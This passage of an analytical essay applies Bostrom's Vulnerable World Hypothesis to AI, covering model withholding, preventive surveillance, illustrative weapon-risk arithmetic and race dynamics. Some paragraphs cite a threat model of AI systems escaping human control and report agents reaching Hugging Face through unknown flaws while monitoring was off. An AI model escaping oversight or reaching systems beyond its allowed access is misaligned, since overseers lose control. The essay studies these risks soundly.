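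This slowness is the best reason to control models as well. Bostrom argues that even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, getting the protective ones first helps, and gaining a little time can be worthwhile. Mozilla made its repairs while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release. The blog jyn.dev credits two restricted programs, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, with helping companies and governments find and fix flaws before open models had the same ability.

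The value of a delay depends on how quickly people install repairs during it. Suppose a company withholds a model, software makers repair the flaws the model can find, and an equivalent open model appears six months after the repairs. If half of the unpatched browsers update each month, fewer than 2 percent are still vulnerable when the open model appears. If only 2 percent of the unpatched waterworks update each month, 89 percent are still vulnerable. A lag of 4 to 7 months is long enough to protect most browsers but far too short to protect most infrastructure.

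Nielsen replies that some safety work shortens the time available. Methods that made chatbots more polite and reliable also made them popular, which attracted money and talent to the race for superintelligence. That is a reasonable objection to safeguards that customers like, but a much weaker objection to withholding a model, since a company that doesn't sell its best product gives up revenue.

### Preventive policing

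If models spread and the necessary materials are everywhere, the remaining option is to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom argues that the threat of punishment is not enough, because some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would attack even if they were certain to be caught. States would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing mass destruction.

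He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI systems analyze the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

Making the system accurate would be harder than making it cheap. Suppose it monitors eight billion people, 8,000 of whom are planning mass destruction, and flags one innocent person in 10,000 as a plotter. It would flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public in the easy-nukes scenario would probably accept jailing innocent people at that ratio after a few major cities had been destroyed.

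The system would also miss some plotters. If it stopped 99.9 percent of them and the rest all succeeded, there would be eight attacks. Eight homemade nuclear bombs would not devastate civilization by Bostrom's definition, but eight releases of the bio-doom agent would. Surveillance is therefore most reliable against weapons that must be used many times to devastate civilization.

A system like this would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within a week of its publication. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn it on for its own purposes. Even without a coup or a crisis, people who believed that everything they said was being recorded might stop expressing unpopular opinions. A world government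 strong enough to make every state take part could also become an inescapable tyranny.

Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent parties have to agree before it operates, and so that officials see only the information they need. He thinks a well-intentioned system built in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by making it unnecessary to build a worse one in a panic. He concludes that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason for stronger policing, which people have to weigh against the reasons on the other side. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

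Nielsen agrees that surveillance has been important to safety in many fields, including aviation and nuclear weapons, but warns that trusting the authorities to use it well is "a recipe for authoritarianism". He prefers technical limits on what the watchers can learn. In DNA synthesis, for instance, encryption could let a supplier check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without reading the customer's design. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system this way. Checking DNA orders is also much easier than watching everything people do, because a supplier has to examine only the orders it receives.

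Policing people would work poorly against AI agents in particular. Bostrom's tags would record a vandal typing the instruction, but officers might have only seconds to react, and the agent could then continue on a computer in another country. One country without monitoring could be enough to defeat the system, as Bostrom says of biological attacks that could kill billions. Supervising large data centers would be faster and much less intrusive than monitoring everyone. But it would work only against systems that need data centers, and if Epoch AI's finding about consumer hardware continues to hold, that protection would last about a year for any given level of ability.

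## What counts as drawing a black ball on each reading

Controls on models, materials or people help only if they are in place in time, so governments need to know which event would start the danger. Bostrom calls that event drawing a black ball. If AI is itself the weapon, the draw might be the training or release of a single model. If AI instead lowers the barriers to other weapons, there may be no single event to identify as the draw, because the weapon could be decades old and the model could look harmless.

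### One technology or a set of capabilities

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technological development will at some point produce "a set of capabilities" that makes devastation extremely likely, but his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability requires "some technology" that is both very destructive and very easy to use. A known pathogen and an AI model that coaches beginners through laboratory work could clearly form a dangerous set of capabilities. But neither meets the Type-1 definition alone, because the model destroys nothing by itself and the pathogen is hard to make without help.

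The model and the pathogen can together be a black ball, because Bostrom counts procedures and ideas as technologies. Making the pathogen with the model's help is a procedure, and it could be both destructive and easy. Bostrom's hypothetical homemade nuclear bomb is a similar combination. Glass, metal and batteries are old and harmless, and the black ball is the discovery that one arrangement of them explodes.

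Drawing a black ball can take two steps. In Bostrom and van der Merwe's *How vulnerable is the world?*, a new technique in synthetic biology is published, and a blogger then explains how to misuse it. The blogger does no experiments, but the post completes the draw. An AI model could give the same explanation privately to anyone who asked, with no public post to alert the authorities.

This broad definition counts every necessary part of a combination as a black ball, so almost everything qualifies. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that defends open technological progress against Bostrom's argument, notes that if nuclear war or AI killed billions of people, quantum mechanics or the von Neumann architecture (the basic design of most computers) would turn out to have been a black ball. Nobody could have predicted that when they were new. The term is more useful when applied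 to the whole combination. We can then ask which part completed it, because people could still have withheld that part.

### Three accounts of the draw

In the urn metaphor, AI could be the black ball, turn gray balls black, or be tied to other balls and pull them out.

If AI is the black ball, the draw could be the training of a model, its release or a leak of its weights. After training, only the company's staff can use the model, which is too few people for a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom would probably still say the company had drawn the ball, because he describes black balls that remain hard to use for several years after they emerge from the urn. He also writes of vulnerabilities "opening and closing". On this view, training is the draw, and the vulnerability opens later, when enough people can run the model. It can close again if people develop an affordable defense, even though nobody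 can undo the invention.

Ordinary business decisions can also create a vulnerability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which a capable AI system has, or could get, enough access, resources and permissions to escape human control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a malfunction or misalignment, meaning that the system's goals conflict with what people want. A company might train a model without incident and create the danger a year later by connecting it to power stations. The playbook speculates that most paths from such a state eventually lead to loss of control, though this could take a long time. At a constant 1 percent chance per year, the probability is 63 percent over a century but less than 10 percent over a decade, and people could withdraw the permissions during that decade.

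A company can test a model before releasing it, so people could know in advance that AI was about to become a black ball if the tests were good enough. While the company has the only copy, it can delete the model, although a rival may soon train another. Once the model is published, copies could outlast the company. Bostrom makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which could remain in large numbers even if civilization lost the ability to build new ones.

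The recoloring account fits the threshold-lowering reading. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* infers from Bostrom's remark about opening and closing that a ball's color depends on the balls drawn before it. If a cheap defense against nuclear explosions had existed before anyone found an easy way to make a bomb, the easy bomb would never have been black. The essay discusses such antidotes, but a new tool could also turn an old gray ball black by removing whatever made the weapon hard to build or use.

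Whether a technology is a black ball can depend on circumstances. Bostrom suggests that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and fight far from home were a black-ball event for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, though the same inventions did not destroy the societies that made them.

If AI lowers the barriers to an existing weapon, the ball turns black when the last bottleneck disappears. That final change may have nothing to do with AI. It could be a cheaper machine or a supplier that stops checking its customers. People might not notice, because each change looks minor and nobody tests a whole weapons project from beginning to end, so they might learn that the ball had turned black only from an attack. But this case is also the easiest to reverse, because restoring a single bottleneck can turn the ball gray again, even if every copy of the model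 still exists.

The idea of linked balls comes from Bostrom's discussion of whether people can choose the order in which they invent things. He suggests imagining strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. He also imagines the urn as a long tube, because some technologies have to come before others, and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. The image of linked balls describes discovery, so it fits AI that finds new weapons but not AI that helps people build a weapon already out of the urn.

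An elastic band is a better image than a string here, because AI that can do research would arrive some time before it discovered an easy weapon. In that time, companies could restrict the most dangerous kinds of research, if they could identify them. Bostrom adds that the balls might have textures that give some clue to their color. Stopping the AI would not help once the weapon was widely known.

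| Account | What completes the danger | When people could know | Whether they could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the black ball | Enough people can run the model | Before release, if the tests are good | Only while there are few copies |
| AI turns gray balls black | An old weapon loses its last bottleneck | Perhaps only after an attack | Yes, by restoring a bottleneck |
| AI pulls out linked balls | Someone uses AI to find an easy weapon | When someone recognizes the discovery as dangerous | Not after the discovery spreads |

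### Making the moderately easy bomb easier

In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, a semi-skilled team of five works for a year to make one small bomb. The scenario starts slightly short of a Type-1 vulnerability, so it shows how recoloring could happen gradually. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, so the example again assumes 8,000 willing people.

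The other numbers in this example are invented. A quarter of the 8,000 have the skills, and one in 20 of those joins a team of five, which makes 20 teams. Half of the teams finish a bomb before the police find them or the members fall out, so the world should expect ten bombs. Suppose it would take 1,000 bombs to devastate civilization, mainly because people would abandon the remaining cities and the economy would collapse.

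AI then makes the project easier in stages. First it replaces the skills required, so all 8,000 people qualify. Then it cuts the work from a year to a month, which raises the chance of finishing from 50 to 90 percent. Finally it reduces the number of people needed. The chance of finding each additional accomplice is about 47 percent, which makes the chance of finding a full team of five one in 20. The right-hand column adds a condition absent from Bostrom's scenario, that only one project in 10,000 can get the nuclear material.

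| Effort per bomb | Expected bombs | Expected bombs if material is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Five semi-skilled people, one year | 10 | 0.001 |
| Five people of any skill, one year | 40 | 0.004 |
| Five people of any skill, one month | 72 | 0.007 |
| Three people of any skill, one month | 540 | 0.05 |
| Two people of any skill, one month | 1,700 | 0.17 |
| One person of any skill, one month | 7,200 | 0.72 |

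Without the scarcity, the scenario becomes a Type-1 vulnerability when the required team size falls to somewhere between three people and two. Replacing skill multiplies the number of bombs by four, and saving time multiplies it by 1.8. Removing the need for accomplices multiplies it by 100, because lone attackers don't have to find anyone and five people can make five bombs instead of one. If this is roughly right, AI that replaces a team is much more dangerous than AI that only trains its members. But an AI agent can't do all of a team's physical work, so some projects might still need two or three people.

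The position of the line is uncertain. If each bomb killed 50,000 people, 1.2 billion deaths would take 24,000 bombs, so the 7,200 successful attackers would have to make more than three each. They might have time at a month per bomb, but governments would start searching homes after the first explosions. If the weapon were Bostrom's bio-doom agent instead of a bomb, the top row would be well past the line, because a single success is enough.

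In the real world, nuclear weapons belong in the right-hand column because the material is scarce. AI multiplies the expected number of bombs by 720, but that number stays below one. For it to reach 1,000, lone attackers would need about a one-in-seven chance of getting the material, even with perfect advice, so nuclear weapons remain a gray ball if AI only gives advice.

A much easier way to produce fissile material could make nuclear weapons a black ball, with or without AI. Bostrom wants to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because any process that needs less energy or a smaller plant weakens the barrier to building a bomb. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that a ban would mostly stop peaceful users such as General Electric, while North Korea or Iran carried on. That is a good objection if the aim is to keep bombs from those two governments. But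 a Type-1 vulnerability depends much more on whether individuals can buy the equipment, and a ban could make it harder for them to do so if manufacturers obeyed it.

### Several weapons at once

A general AI model could recolor several balls together, and this changes the odds in an unexpected way. Suppose there are ten dangerous technologies, and each has a 2 percent chance of crossing the line into a Type-1 vulnerability within some period. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one crosses is

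$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

Now suppose that a technology can cross the line only if AI becomes good enough to remove a barrier they all share. There is a 10 percent chance of that, and if it happens, each technology has a 20 percent chance of crossing. Each one still has a 2 percent chance overall, but the probability that at least one crosses falls to

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx 9\%.$$

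The expected number of crossings is 0.2 in both cases. With a shared cause, they are concentrated in fewer possible futures.

| | Independent, 2% each | Shared cause, 2% each | Shared cause, 4% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one crosses | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| At least three cross | 0.09% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

One crossing may be enough for devastation, so a shared cause reduces the danger if the odds for each technology stay the same. But AI could raise those odds. The last column assumes a 20 percent chance that the shared barrier disappears, which doubles the odds for each technology and raises the chance of at least one crossing back to about 18 percent.

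Several crossings together would also be much harder to handle than one. Governments that could track a single kind of laboratory equipment might not manage three unrelated industries at once. If crossings are independent, three or more technologies cross together in fewer than one period in a thousand, so a government could reasonably prepare for one at a time, which it couldn't do if the crossings shared a cause.

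A shared cause also makes the first crossing a much stronger warning about other technologies. If one technology crosses, the chance that any given other one also crosses during the period rises from 2 to 20 percent. After an AI-assisted biological attack, governments would have good reason to check other weapons too, which they wouldn't if the cause were an advance in biology alone.

The best place to intervene also differs. When the causes are independent, making one of the ten technologies completely safe lowers the chance of at least one crossing only from 18 to 17 percent. With the shared cause, halving the chance that AI removes the barrier also halves the 9 percent chance of at least one crossing. But if the barrier disappears anyway, for instance because someone publishes a model's weights, governments have to deal with each of the ten technologies separately.

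### Races and accidents

If AI devastates civilization without anyone wanting it to, it is not a Type-1 black ball. Bostrom mentions in a note that a race to build superintelligence could be Type 2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to do something disastrous. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take more risk.

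Bostrom explains the category with an alternative history of the first nuclear test. Suppose that careful calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of setting the atmosphere on fire, and that another ten years of study would have settled the question. The scientists would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the test had ended all life, nobody would have intended it. Bostrom still considers this a Type-2a case, because rivalry pushed the scientists to take a known risk.

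By his standard, an unintended disaster counts as Type 0 only if it comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. That means the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate, because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the costs.

Suppose an AI company estimates that launching its system now carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and that another year of safety work would cut this to 1 percent. It also believes that if it waits, a rival will launch first, with a 20 percent risk. Launching now looks less dangerous than waiting, although both companies would prefer an agreement to wait. A disaster here would be Type 2a. Suppose instead that all developers work together, put the risk at one in a million after thorough tests, and launch. If a flaw that none of them could reasonably have found made the real risk 50 percent, the resulting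 disaster would be Type 0.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sorts, by immediate cause, the mistakes that could lead people to deploy AI that humanity would not survive. The causes include developers failing to recognize that a system is misaligned or how powerful it is, and someone deploying a system involuntarily or on purpose. These categories only partly determine which of Bostrom's types a case belongs to. Unrecognized misalignment seems to fit Type 0, unless the developers missed the problem because a race left them no time to look, in which case it is Type 2a. ARCHES also includes uncoordinated development, in which no single team is mainly responsible for the technology. That could be closer to Type 2b, where many small contributions add up to a disaster.

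It may be hard to tell which type a real accident belongs to. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through flaws that nobody knew about, which looks like bad luck. But the company had monitoring software that it wasn't running on those tests, and it is unclear whether a developer without competitors would have switched it on.

The type of black ball matters because the remedies differ. More careful testing can prevent a Type-0 disaster if the first developer does it and no careless developer follows. Stopping a Type-2a race requires an agreement that the participants can trust, since one company's caution may only let another take the lead. Neither remedy would stop a vandal who already had the model. A single system could create a Type-2a danger while companies race to launch it and a Type-1 danger after somebody publishes the weights.

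### A matter of degree

Nielsen prefers to treat vulnerability as a spectrum rather than ask whether the hypothesis is true or false. This view is also an objection to the urn metaphor, because if the world becomes more or less vulnerable as technologies and institutions change, there may never be a single draw that turns a safe world into a doomed one.

His reason is that a technology's destructive power depends on the world around it. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a world with a fire code. Some of the relevant facts aren't technological, since whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Nielsen uses the word "technia" for collections of technologies that exist together. The hypothesis is then about which of these collections humanity will pass through, and whether catastrophe is almost inevitable in any of them.

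This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the urn, in which every ball has a fixed color. It is much weaker against the recoloring account, which already makes color depend on circumstances. The bomb example has no natural boundary between 540 and 1,700 bombs, so the line at 1,000 is a choice, as is Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population.

But a change of degree can be fast enough to look like a sudden draw. For a weapon that needs only one success, an expected 0.1 successes means about a 10 percent chance of devastation, and an expected three means 95 percent. AI could take the world from the first to the second by making each attempt about 30 times as likely to succeed. In the earlier example of a five-step project, help with three steps made success 19 times as likely. A world could therefore spend decades near the safe end of Nielsen's spectrum, then cross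 most of it within a few generations of AI models.

### Whether destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving along such a spectrum. In a blog post on Bostrom's paper, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. He had not yet seen anyone show a data series with that trend for any of them.

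Hanson quotes Kevin Kelly and Anders Sandberg in support. Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. In 2018 Sandberg plotted a historical index of how deadly weapons are in theory. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

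These observations are good evidence that weapons can become far more powerful without making individuals more dangerous. They also count against assuming that every new technology brings the world closer to a Type-1 vulnerability. AI might be another technology that strengthens large organizations but changes little for lone attackers.

But the evidence is a poor guide to AI in particular. Sandberg made his comparison before the current generation of AI models existed, and AI agents may weaken the barrier he identified, the need for a large team. Recorded damage could also stay flat until shortly before a vulnerability opened. In the bomb example with scarce material, AI makes the project hundreds of times easier, but the expected number of bombs stays below one, so someone counting explosions would probably see no trend. If the material then became easy to get, the expected number would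 jump to 7,200.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely but extreme scenarios that favor more government control are hard to weigh against equally extreme ones that favor less, such as a permanent world tyranny. This is a good reason to be careful about basing policies on the urn metaphor, but it is irrelevant to whether AI makes weapons easier to use.

A better data series would measure what a small group can do rather than how much harm such groups have done. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute now has something close to this, and its estimates of the length of task that AI can complete have risen quickly. These estimates measure ability in tests, not damage, so they only partly answer Hanson. For biology, there has been only one large laboratory trial, which can't show a trend.
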